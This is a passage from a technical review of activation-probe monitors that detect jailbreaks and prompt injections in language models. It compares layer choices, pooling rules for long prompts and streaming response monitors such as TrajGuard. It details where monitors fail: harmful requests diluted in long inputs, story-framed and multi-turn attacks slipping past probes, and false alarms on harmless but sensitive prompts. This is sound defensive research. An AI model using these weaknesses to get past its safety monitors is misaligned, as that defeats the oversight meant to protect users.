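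They do measure the effect on harmless prompts for their full defence, EEG-Defender. For each layer, it stores one average activation for benign prompts and another for refused harmful prompts. Each of the first 24 of the 32 layers then votes "harmful" if a new prompt's activation is closer to the harmful average. Vicuna refuses if more than 12 layers vote "harmful".

| Model | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it | Harmless prompts answered without it | Harmless prompts answered with it |
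|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 87.3% | 8.4% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 | 27.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 92.3% |

The defence was uneven across the ten attack methods. One method that automatically rewrites its prompts still succeeded 30% of the time on Vicuna and 40% on Llama 2. Leaving out the late layers helped modestly. When the vote included all 32 of Vicuna's layers, average attack success rose by 5% compared with the 24-layer version.

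Azov and colleagues got far worse results when they rebuilt EEG-Defender on Vicuna and tested it on other data. Their version flagged 77% of harmless texts but only 18% of the textual jailbreaks, which is worse than flagging texts at random.

Unlike the original, the rebuilt version averaged distances instead of counting votes, and it included jailbreaks in its harmful average. Zhao and colleagues had already found that including jailbreaks made the defence worse, presumably because they pull the harmful average towards the benign one. Most of the rebuilt version's benign examples were exam questions, while the harmless test texts included hotel reviews, so its benign average may have represented exam questions more than harmless text in general. Even so, such a large failure shows that the defence depends heavily on the prompts used to compute the averages.

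### What later studies found about layers

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, provide some support for using early layers. They trained a separate classifier for each layer of eight models. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional block (prompts by tokens by activation values) and used tensor decomposition to summarize each prompt in 20 numbers. Jailbreak and benign prompts became reliably separable at early layers in all the model families.

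The eight models included three with no instruction or safety training and one modified to remove its refusal behaviour. The classifiers could separate jailbreaks in these models too, so they don't seem to depend on anything that safety training adds. They may instead be detecting the form of the prompt. The data consisted mainly of role play, invented personas and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and early layers could pick up such wording without representing the harm in the request. The study didn't test algorithmically optimized jailbreaks.

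Nikolenko and colleagues found their best signal deeper in the network, using a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Normally a model turns only its final activation into next-token probabilities. A technique called the logit lens does the same with the activation at an intermediate layer. The uncertainty of the resulting probabilities is their entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

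The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. One of the study's scores is the share of steps from one prompt token to the next in which entropy changes in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down and the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy falls in three of the four steps and the score is 0.75.

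About 69% of the way through the layers, this score separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an average AUC of 0.941 on Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. The score was useful from roughly 50% to 85% of the network's depth. At the final layer, the AUC fell to 0.567 on Gemma but only to 0.929 on Qwen, so how much worse late layers perform depends strongly on the model.

The result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the study's title suggests, because the harmful prompts were mostly plain, undisguised requests. The method also reads every prompt token, so it doesn't show which layer is best for reading only the last token. The average AUC dropped to between 0.35 and 0.44 when harmless prompts written to resemble harmful requests replaced the ordinary ones. An AUC below 0.5 means the score tended to rank the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues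 conclude that their signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful.

The detector that Azov and colleagues built reads the last token and combines several layers. At each layer, it finds the k training prompts with the most similar activations and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over adjacent layers. For example, if k = 5 and 5, 4 and 3 of the matching prompts are malicious at three layers, the shares are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average, 0.8, would exceed the 0.65 threshold the study used for text on Phi-3.5.

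For each model, the range of layers was chosen on a separate validation set to miss the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The table shows the ranges chosen for text and the results on new data.

| Model | Number of layers | Range chosen for text | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 34 | First half | 20% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 32 | First half | 39% | 0.5% |
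| SmolVLM2 | 24 | Second half | 30% | 0.2% |

The best range of layers also depended on the type of input. All three models accept images, and for attacks that used images, the best range on Gemma-3 moved to the second half of the network. A layer that works for text may therefore work poorly in a product that also accepts images.

On SmolVLM2, the detector missed 81% of textual attacks when it used the first half of the layers, and 60% when it used layers and other settings chosen for that model. These attacks included jailbreaks and prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions. The new settings also changed the number of neighbours and how far the activations were compressed, so the layers may account for only part of the improvement.

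### What reading an early layer saves

Stopping at an early layer can save computation, but it doesn't reduce the amount of text released. If a monitor refuses a prompt after layer 12 of 32, the model skips the other 20 layers, or about 62% of the prefill computation. EEG-Defender needs 24 layers for its vote, so it can skip at most a quarter of that computation.

These savings apply only to prompts the monitor stops. Harmless prompts have to go through all the layers anyway for the model to answer them. If a service refuses 2% of its prompts at layer 12, it saves about 1.25% of its total prefill computation. Most builders should therefore choose the layer that detects best, even if it is late.

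If the monitor runs on a separate model, as it might for a customer who can't access the protected model's activations, that model can stop halfway through its layers on every prompt because it doesn't have to write an answer. Azov and colleagues measured 174 milliseconds for Gemma-3 to process 1,000 tokens and another 43 to look up similar prompts. If all layers take equally long, stopping halfway would reduce the total from 217 milliseconds to about 130. On Phi-3.5, the lookup took 420 milliseconds, compared with 292 for the model's full pass, so a faster classifier would save more time there than stopping at an earlier layer.

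### Choosing a layer when the studies disagree

The five studies used different kinds of prompts and asked different questions, which probably explains much of their disagreement.

| Study | What it tries to separate | Tokens it reads | Layers that worked well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, EEG-Defender | Unrefused harmful prompts from benign ones, after training on refused ones | Last | Early, up to about layer 12 of 32 |
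| Kirch and colleagues | Successful from failed jailbreaks | Last | Accuracy rises slightly with depth |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Mainly role-play jailbreaks from benign prompts | All | Already separable early |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Mostly plain harmful requests from ordinary prompts | All | About 50–85% of depth |
| Azov and colleagues | Jailbreaks and prompt injections from harmless inputs | Last | Early for text on two models, late on the third |

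A probe that predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed needs information about how the model will respond, which should become clearer in later layers. The slight rise that Kirch and colleagues found fits this. A probe that looks for a harmful subject can use earlier layers, especially if it was trained only on plain requests. If its training data include jailbreaks, it may also recognize them in late layers, so the argument for early layers is weaker.

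Middle layers may have worked best in the entropy study partly because of its method. The logit lens takes the step that converts the final layer's activations into token probabilities and applies it to activations the model hasn't finished processing. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the probabilities. An ordinary probe avoids this problem because it learns separate weights for each layer, so its best layer could be different.

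Builders can avoid choosing a single layer by averaging scores over a range of layers, or by reading every layer, as the Anthropic probe does. Otherwise, they have to compare layers on their own model, and the result can depend heavily on the test data. Azov and colleagues made this comparison for PIShield, a last-token probe for prompt injections, using the same validation data to train the probe, choose its layer and set its threshold. Layer 1 did best on that data and met the limit of 0.1% false alarms, but the same probe flagged nearly all harmless texts from other sources. To catch this kind of failure before release, builders should compare layers on sources of harmless prompts and types of attack that weren't in the probe's training data.

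## Checking every token of a long prompt

A harmful request can appear anywhere in a prompt, and some prompts are far longer than a jailbreak template. A user can paste in an entire codebase, for example, and Gemini accepts about a million tokens. A last-token probe can miss a harmful request that appears earlier in the prompt. The alternative is to score every token and combine the scores, up to a million of them, into one number for a single decision. Researchers call the method of combining them a pooling rule, and this rule strongly affects what a prompt-stage monitor catches.

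### Four pooling rules

A prompt of T tokens has T scores, s(1) to s(T). In a basic probe, each score is the weighted sum w·h(t) + b for the activation at token t. The simplest pooling rule gives every token the same weight:

mean = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(T)] / T

Averaging the activations first and then applying the weights gives the same result. Training therefore needs less storage, because the builder can keep one averaged vector per prompt instead of one per token.

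The exponential moving average (EMA) is a running score that changes with every token. The prompt's final score is the highest value that the average reaches:

E(t) = α × s(t) + (1 − α) × E(t − 1), with E(0) = 0

score = the largest of E(1), …, E(T)

If α is 0.5, the newest token makes up half of the average, the token before it a quarter, and so on, so the last four tokens account for about 94%.

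Attention weighting learns which tokens should count most. The probe has two sets of weights, one (v) for how harmful a token looks and one (q) for how much that token should matter:

score = Σ a(t) × v·h(t), where a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σ exp(q·h(j))

Both sums run over every token in the prompt, so the attention weights a(t) add up to 1. A probe can have several such pairs of weights, called heads, and add up their results.

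The maximum of rolling means comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. It averages the scores in every window of n consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

score = the largest value of [s(t − n + 1) + … + s(t)] / n

This is the highest token score in the prompt when n = 1 and the mean of all its token scores when n = T.

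### The rules applied to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, each scored between 0 and 1. Ten consecutive tokens make up a harmful request and score 0.8 each. The word "kill", used harmlessly in a comment about computer processes, scores 0.9. The other 989 tokens score 0.1 each. The table compares this prompt with a harmless version, in which ten more tokens scoring 0.1 replace the request.

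| Pooling rule | Score with the harmful request | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.108 | 0.101 |
| Highest token score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5), highest value | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Maximum of rolling means (n = 10) | 0.80 | 0.18 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.6, the mean token score misses the request. The ten harmful tokens raise the mean by only 7/T, which is 0.007 here and would be 0.000007 in a prompt of a million tokens. A threshold of 0.105 would catch this prompt, but it would also flag any harmless text whose tokens score 0.11 on average. Using the highest token score instead causes false alarms, because the word "kill" sets off the alarm even without the request.

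The moving average and the rolling mean both classify this example correctly, but they fail in different cases. If two consecutive harmless tokens score 0.9, the moving average rises to 0.70 and raises a false alarm, while the highest rolling mean is 0.26. If the harmful passage is three tokens long, the moving average still reaches 0.71, but the rolling mean reaches 0.31 and misses it. A builder who chooses a window must therefore guess how long a harmful passage will be.

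Rules that take a maximum also tend to raise more false alarms as prompts get longer, because there are more chances for a high score. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) measured this with a detector for prompt injections that flags a document if any window of text scores above 0.5. It flagged 6.4% of harmless documents of 20 words and 58.4% of those of 250 words. If each of N windows has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance for the whole document is:

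P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 1% and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, this comes to 98%. The detector still separated harmful from harmless documents of the same length almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. The problem was using one fixed threshold for documents of every length.

### Anthropic's comparison of the mean and the moving average

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested both rules on a model from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Their monitors read only the prompt, partly because a prompt classifier receives the same text as the main model and can reuse its computations. Prompts also make up the vast majority of the tokens a service processes, so reducing computation there matters most.

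The training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. An automated process had rewritten prompts with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were disguised questions about dangerous biology, and some of the disguises did not appear in training. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to break an earlier Anthropic defence and had obtained answers that a separate classifier judged harmful. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a collection with many questions that only sound harmful, so false positive rates were probably higher than on ordinary traffic.

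For comparison, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained separate language models of four sizes as classifiers, which took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model. They scored every monitor on a version of AUC that emphasizes low false positive rates.

| Monitor | Extra compute, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
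| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to the 25% classifier |

The costs in the table are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

The mean probe and the moving-average probe were trained in the same way, on averaged activations. They differ only in how they combine the tokens of a new prompt, so this difference must cause the gap between them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution, since the dangerous content may be only a small fraction of a long input.

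A probe can evidently work with a pooling rule it wasn't trained with, although the same kind of switch failed for the last-token probes in *Before the Last Token*. Training on averages at least exposes the probe to every part of a prompt. But single-token scores vary much more than averages do, so the researchers had to penalize large weights much more strongly than they did for the suffix probe.

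The suffix probe goes back to reading the activation at a single token, the last token of a question added to the end of the prompt. The question asks whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, which makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information in one place. The user also waits slightly longer, because the model has to process the question before the monitor can classify the prompt.

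None of these monitors was tested on attacks designed against it. The people who wrote the 2,500 prompts had attacked a different generation of models and had no access to the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

### Google DeepMind's probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

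Kramár and colleagues ran a harsher test of dilution with probes they built for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from only the input, at a layer halfway through the model. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make the harmful ones, the researchers combined a short request with several code repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, about 3,200 in total, and also used short prompts to choose the alarm thresholds.

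For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes an attention-weighted average within each rolling window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares this design with other rules.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Short harmless coding prompts flagged | Long harmless coding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
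| Moving average | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, as the invented example would suggest. Attention weighting did almost as badly, which is more surprising because it is supposed to pick out the important tokens. It probably failed because its weights have to add up to 1 over the whole prompt. If each of ten harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they get 60% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.17% in one of 900,000. In the selected design, each token shares the total weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is.

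Replacing the attention average with a maximum removed the misses but caused false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts. The moving average had a milder form of the same problem, flagging about 1% of short coding prompts and almost 14% of long ones, which were made by adding code to short ones. The selected probe's false positive rate rose much less, from 0.7% to 1.23%. That is still about one false alarm per 80 long prompts, which may be too many for a product whose users routinely upload codebases.

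The pooling method also mattered for prompts of ordinary length. The mean and moving-average probes had similar false alarm rates on short coding prompts, but the mean probe missed 70.48% of requests disguised with known jailbreaks, while the moving-average probe missed 2.95%. On undisguised short attacks, their miss rates were much closer, at 13.69% and 11.37%. A jailbreak template surrounds the request with other text, so dilution could explain much of the gap on disguised requests. The gap also fits the earlier finding that a probe's score can peak within a disguised request and fall again before the last token.

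The last row of the table shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. But this training took 22 times the resources. The activations for a million tokens take up so much memory that the full set did not fit on the accelerators, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe was nearly as accurate on long prompts without needing these extra resources.

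### Probes against language models on the same prompts

Kramár and colleagues also instructed three Gemini models to classify the prompts. The test error in the next table is a weighted average over nine sets of prompts, in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as each rate of missed attacks.

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed | Test error |
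|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.85% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention in training, maximum in use | 22.01% | 22.97% | 2.50% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |

In the paper's table, Flash has the lowest test error and Pro the second lowest, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that the rolling attention probe with a maximum outperforms all the language models. An appendix reports results with an earlier weighting, in which missed attacks counted only a fifth as much as in the main results. With that weighting, the selected probe has a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%). The statement in *AI Safety at the Frontier* that the probes matched or outperformed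 Flash fits the appendix results better than the main ones.

The probe did better than Flash under the earlier weighting, but it missed 39% of the multi-turn attacks because its threshold was higher, which also reduced false alarms. Whether it is better than Flash therefore depends on how much harm a builder expects from a missed attack. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. The error bars are wide, and the differences between the best probes are not statistically significant.

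In the narrative attacks, the study's test of adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each harmful request as a natural part of a story. The final version makes one attempt per request, without feedback from the monitor, because the researchers found that repeated fresh attempts worked better than revising earlier ones. An attacker who can try several times should therefore get past the probe more often than the 42.46% suggests.

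The multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and escalate until they are openly malicious. The training data contained only 41 of these conversations, which may partly explain the high miss rates. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of the attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11.48% for the selected probe. The rates reported for these harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of them and that the selected probe flagged seven.

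### Matching the rule to the evidence

Other pooling rules sometimes work better than a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, and compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B. Attention weighting, the mean and a rule that weights each token by its own score did best, while the two maximum rules were generally weaker. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires reading the whole conversation. If so, a single window would leave out much of the evidence.

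*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found the reverse when it looked for false statements in long answers, where one false claim can make the answer wrong, just as one short request can make a long prompt harmful. Taking the maximum gave the best average AUC in all six tests. For one model, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 percentage points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, though the prompts also changed, so length may not be the only reason.

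Lowering the alarm threshold can sometimes let the mean score detect harmful prompts padded with harmless text. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), adding harmless sentences to a harmful prompt lowered its mean score below the threshold, but a wide gap remained between that score and those of harmless prompts. A recalibrated threshold caught every padded prompt in the test, and weighting tokens by their own scores kept the result stable without relying on that gap. A threshold chosen on long prompts might also catch some of the 99.13% of long attacks that the Gemini mean probe missed, but those prompts contained far more harmless text, so the remaining gap could be tiny.

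Builders can also require more evidence than one high-scoring window. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that maximum-like rules cause false alarms when a sensitive scientific term appears in a harmless discussion. They instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. On exchanges about chemical weapons, this improved results for three models by one to two percentage points, measured by the AUC variant that emphasizes low false positive rates. Results varied by about as much between training runs, so the gain from this change alone is uncertain.

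One weakness is that the eight highest-scoring windows can all contain the same word, because a new window starts at every token and a single word falls into 16 of them. The study judges prompts together with responses, but the pooling problem is the same in a long prompt. He and colleagues also report that long, harmless conversations between experts remain difficult, because technical terms appear throughout, so many separate windows can score highly.

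### Raising the alarm before the prompt ends

None of these rules requires the monitor to store a million activations. For rolling means, it needs only the scores in the current window and the highest average so far. Kramár and colleagues show that attention weighting needs just two running numbers per head, the current average A and the total weight Z. When a token with weight e and value v arrives, the updates are:

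Z_new = Z + e

A_new = A + (e / Z_new) × (v − A)

If A is 0.2, Z is 9, and the next token has weight 1 and value 0.8, the new average is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. The monitor can then discard the token's activation.

The pooling rule also determines how early the monitor can flag a prompt. A maximum score never falls as more tokens arrive, so the monitor can stop processing as soon as the score crosses the threshold. If the harmful request is at the start of a 900,000-token prompt that the hardware processes in chunks, the service can skip almost all of the prefill. With the mean or attention weighting, later tokens can bring the score back down, so the monitor has to wait for the end of the prompt. As with stopping at an early layer, this saves compute only on prompts the service refuses.

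Later text cannot lower the score, which is also a disadvantage. Suppose a moderator pastes in a threatening message and then asks for help writing a report about it. The message's activations cannot reflect the request that follows, so a high score there will trigger an alarm whatever the moderator asks. Putting the request first could help, because the model could then use it when processing the message. A suffix probe avoids the problem by reading a token that comes after the whole prompt.

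### Intent that the prompt does not show

Better pooling can recover a harmful passage from a long text, but only if the user has already written that passage. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must consider the conversation history, because scoring a single prompt can't capture intent that a multi-turn attack splits across turns.

A chat service normally includes the earlier turns in each new prompt, so a prompt-stage monitor can check the whole conversation again every time the user writes. If the intent becomes clear in the fourth message, the monitor can block the fourth answer, but the user already has the first three. Even this later check was unreliable in the Gemini results, where the selected probe read complete conversations that had become openly malicious and missed about a quarter of them. A ten-token window can reflect earlier turns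 only as far as the model has carried the relevant information into those tokens.

A probe on the response sometimes catches attacks that checks on the prompt miss. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found this with a type of attack that supplies the beginning of a compliant answer. Five prompt-stage defences failed because the activations at the last prompt token resembled those of a model answering a benign request. The harmful instruction appeared earlier in the input, so a probe that scored every token might have caught some of these attacks.

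Other cases depend on what the model writes. A student and an attacker could both ask how a well-known computer worm spread, and the model might respond with a short history or with working code. If the monitor checked only the question, it would either block the student or risk letting the code through, so it has to read the response too.

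## How soon a response reveals a jailbreak

If a service streams its output without delay, the user receives another token for every token the monitor waits. How long the monitor must wait depends on how the model's activations change once the model starts writing. A harmful request presented as a story may produce activations similar to those of any other story request. But to comply, the model must eventually write the harmful part, and its activations may then look more like those of a plain harmful request. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a streaming monitor based on this idea and measured how many tokens it needed.

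### How TrajGuard scores a response

TrajGuard compares each new activation with two reference regions, one benign and one harmful. To build them, Liu and colleagues ran 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions through the model and recorded the activations at the instructions' tokens. They left out harmful responses because models refuse many malicious instructions. They used PCA to compress each activation to 64 numbers, then described each region by its average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which measures how widely the activations spread in each direction.

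The distance from a compressed activation z to a region is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

With one number instead of 64, this is the number of standard deviations between z and the region's average. Suppose the benign average is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful average is 6 with a standard deviation of 2. An activation of 3 lies halfway between the averages, but it is 3 standard deviations from the benign one and only 1.5 from the harmful one. TrajGuard's risk score is the difference between the two distances:

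r = d_benign − d_harmful

In the example, r is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A positive score means that the activation fits the harmful region better.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so TrajGuard smooths them before it raises an alarm:

1. At each of eight layers, it averages r over the latest eight tokens, leaving out extreme values.
2. It averages the results over the eight layers to get R(t).
3. It updates a moving average, p(t) = 0.2 × R(t) + 0.8 × p(t − 1), which starts at 0.
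4. If p(t) reaches the threshold at three tokens in a row, it pauses the response and asks a language model to judge the prompt and the text so far.

If the judge outputs "unsafe", the response ends. If it outputs "safe", TrajGuard resets the moving average to 0 and the model continues generating. In the main experiments, the judge was the protected model itself with separate instructions.

The smoothing delays the alarm even when the risk is high from the start. If the threshold is 1 and R(t) is 2 at every token, the moving average first passes the threshold at token 4, and the third consecutive reading above it triggers the alarm at token 6. If R(t) is 1.1 at every token, the alarm comes at token 13.

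Liu and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't adjust any model's weights. It still needs the 18,000 labelled instructions, a set of jailbreaks for choosing the eight layers, and benign examples for setting the threshold.

### When the activations drift

At the end of the prompt, the average score for jailbreaks often overlapped with the benign region. It then drifted towards the harmful region as the model wrote, much faster on some models than on others. On Llama-2-7B, the average took more than 37 tokens to cross the threshold, while on Vicuna-7B it crossed almost immediately. Builders therefore can't assume that a detection delay measured on one model applies to another.

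These averages may also make the drift look more gradual than it is. If half the responses changed abruptly at token 10 and the other half at token 60, the average would change in two steps even though each response changed only once. A builder deciding how many tokens to wait needs the distribution of alarm times as well as the average curve.

For most of the 12 types of attack in the study, the alarm came on average between tokens 18 and 33, or after roughly 14 to 25 English words. The slowest average was about 86 tokens, for DeepInception, which nests a request inside several layers of fiction. This longer delay isn't necessarily more dangerous, because a nested story can take a while to reach anything harmful. In one of the study's examples, the alarm came after 16 tokens, when the model had repeated an opening line dictated by the attacker but hadn't yet given any instructions.

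A safety score can also move in the opposite direction. In an earlier study, *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording, and followed the probes' scores token by token through the responses. In an example with DeepInception, the score stayed on the safe side throughout. In another example, the score indicated harm while the model was refusing, but not when the model later gave harmful instructions. A monitor based on this probe could have raised an alarm during the refusal and missed the harmful text that followed.

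The likely reason is that these probes, like the late-layer probes discussed earlier, partly tracked refusal. When He, Xu and colleagues converted the probes' directions into words, two of the three types of probe gave words such as "Sure" at the safe end and "cannot" at the harmful end. TrajGuard's reference regions also come only from prompts, so its score could partly track refusal too. Before relying on such a score, a builder should check on real responses that it rises when the model complies with a harmful request.

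### What the 95% defence rate includes

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on four models, using 100 harmful requests to generate prompts for the 12 types of attack. They compared it with two guard models, which are text classifiers. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Protected model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
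| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The study's main result is an average defence rate of 95%, which counts every attack that failed, including those that would have failed anyway. TrajGuard cut the average attack success rate from about 65% with no defence to about 5%, so it stopped roughly 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

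The guard models read only the prompt, while TrajGuard also used the response. Because they differ in both timing and method, the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the results. Part of TrajGuard's advantage could come from its judge having some of the response to read, and a guard model given the same unfinished responses might have done as well. Even with only the prompt, Qwen3Guard let through slightly fewer attacks than TrajGuard on Mistral.

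One of the study's variants comes closer to separating the two effects. It drops the activation monitor and has the judge read the response every 40 tokens. On harmless prompts, it had the same false positive rate as the full system but added 750 milliseconds per response, compared with 190 for the full system. This is good evidence that reading activations saves computation by calling the judge less often. Because the comparison covers only harmless prompts, it doesn't show whether reading activations also helps catch more attacks.

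The judge is also essential for keeping false alarms down. In a test that combined harmless XSTest questions with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection, removing the judge raised the share of refusals added by TrajGuard from 1.0 to 18.4 percentage points. TrajGuard's reported false positive rate of under 1.5% counts only these added refusals. Without TrajGuard, Vicuna already refused 37% of the XSTest questions. TrajGuard added about 1.5 percentage points on XSTest and nothing on Alpaca. The activation monitor called the judge an average of 0.47 times per XSTest question and 0.06 times per Alpaca instruction, so a service with many sensitive but harmless questions would pause its responses much more often than one with mostly ordinary traffic.

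TrajGuard added an average of 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 42.8 for Qwen3Guard. Most of TrajGuard's delay probably comes from the judge, since the activation monitor added only 0.8 milliseconds per response when tested without the judge.

The judge also missed some attacks that the activation monitor had flagged. Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on separate examples of DeepInception and of requests written in cipher. The success rate of cipher attacks fell from 10–19% to 4–10%, depending on the model, and the rate for DeepInception fell from 6–19% to 0–6%. The monitor hadn't changed, so it must already have flagged many of these attacks before the original judge let them continue.

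Requiring three consecutive readings is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms. On Vicuna, requiring only one reading lowered attack success from 5% to 2%, but added 8.9 points to the false positive rate instead of 1.5. Requiring five readings doubled attack success to 10% and added 0.8 points to the false positive rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra successes to later interception. But five readings take only two tokens longer than three, which seems too little to double the number of successful attacks. More likely, some attacks keep the score above the threshold for only a few tokens.

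### Recall before the first token and after it

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers have to compare the same signal at different points in the same responses. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for six signals in *TERM*. TERM is a defence that scales the updates one layer makes to the activations, depending on how the model's attention changes. For the timing experiment, they switched off the scaling and only recorded the signals.

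Four of the signals use attention entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention over the preceding text. It is the entropy of the token's K attention weights, calculated with the earlier formula for next-token entropy and divided by log K so that it falls between 0 and 1. With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12 because nearly all the attention goes to one token. These signals come from attention weights rather than from a probe on activations, so the exact recall figures may not carry over to a probe.

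Dang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model 650 jailbreak prompts from seven families of attack and 550 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and had it write at most 32 tokens per prompt. They set each signal's threshold on training data so that at most 5% of harmless responses would raise an alarm at any point in the 32 steps, then measured recall on other prompts.

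The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that had raised an alarm by each step, averaged over the 21 combinations of model and attack, each weighted equally. Step 1 comes before the first response token, so the monitor has processed 3 response tokens by step 4 and 31 by step 32.

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated change in attention entropy | 41.8% | 48.3% | 64.9% | 68.9% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
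| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 60.9% | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| Change compared with earlier changes | 0.0% | 32.0% | 39.9% | 42.9% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| Entropy of next-token probabilities | 4.9% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| One minus the highest next-token probability | 2.7% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Size of change, ignoring direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

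The software computes the accumulated signal by subtracting the average attention entropy near the end of the prompt from the entropy over the latest eight tokens, scaling the difference by the size of recent changes, and taking a moving average. More than half of the signal's eventual detections came before the model had written anything, and 84% came by step 4. Plain attention entropy started more slowly but had almost caught up by step 32, so accumulating the changes mainly led to earlier detection.

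A monitor that reads only the prompt can probably do better than the table shows. Each signal had one threshold for all six horizons, set high enough to limit false alarms over 32 readings. A monitor that reads only once could use a lower threshold and still flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, which would raise its recall at step 1. The gain from waiting is therefore probably smaller than the rise from 41.8% to 77.3%.

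The two signals based on next-token probabilities did poorly at every step. They measure only how uncertain the model is, not which words it gives high probability, so their poor results are little evidence of how well Temporal Logit Observability, the word-list method described earlier, works.

The accumulated signal detected jailbreaks well only after Dang and colleagues changed which direction counted as suspicious. Originally, a high value triggered an alarm, and recall stayed near zero throughout, apparently because attacks tended to lower the signal. Anyone building a detector would need to check the direction on the model it protects, and perhaps again when new types of attack appear. The test prompts came from the same seven families of attack as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the chosen direction would work for an unfamiliar family.

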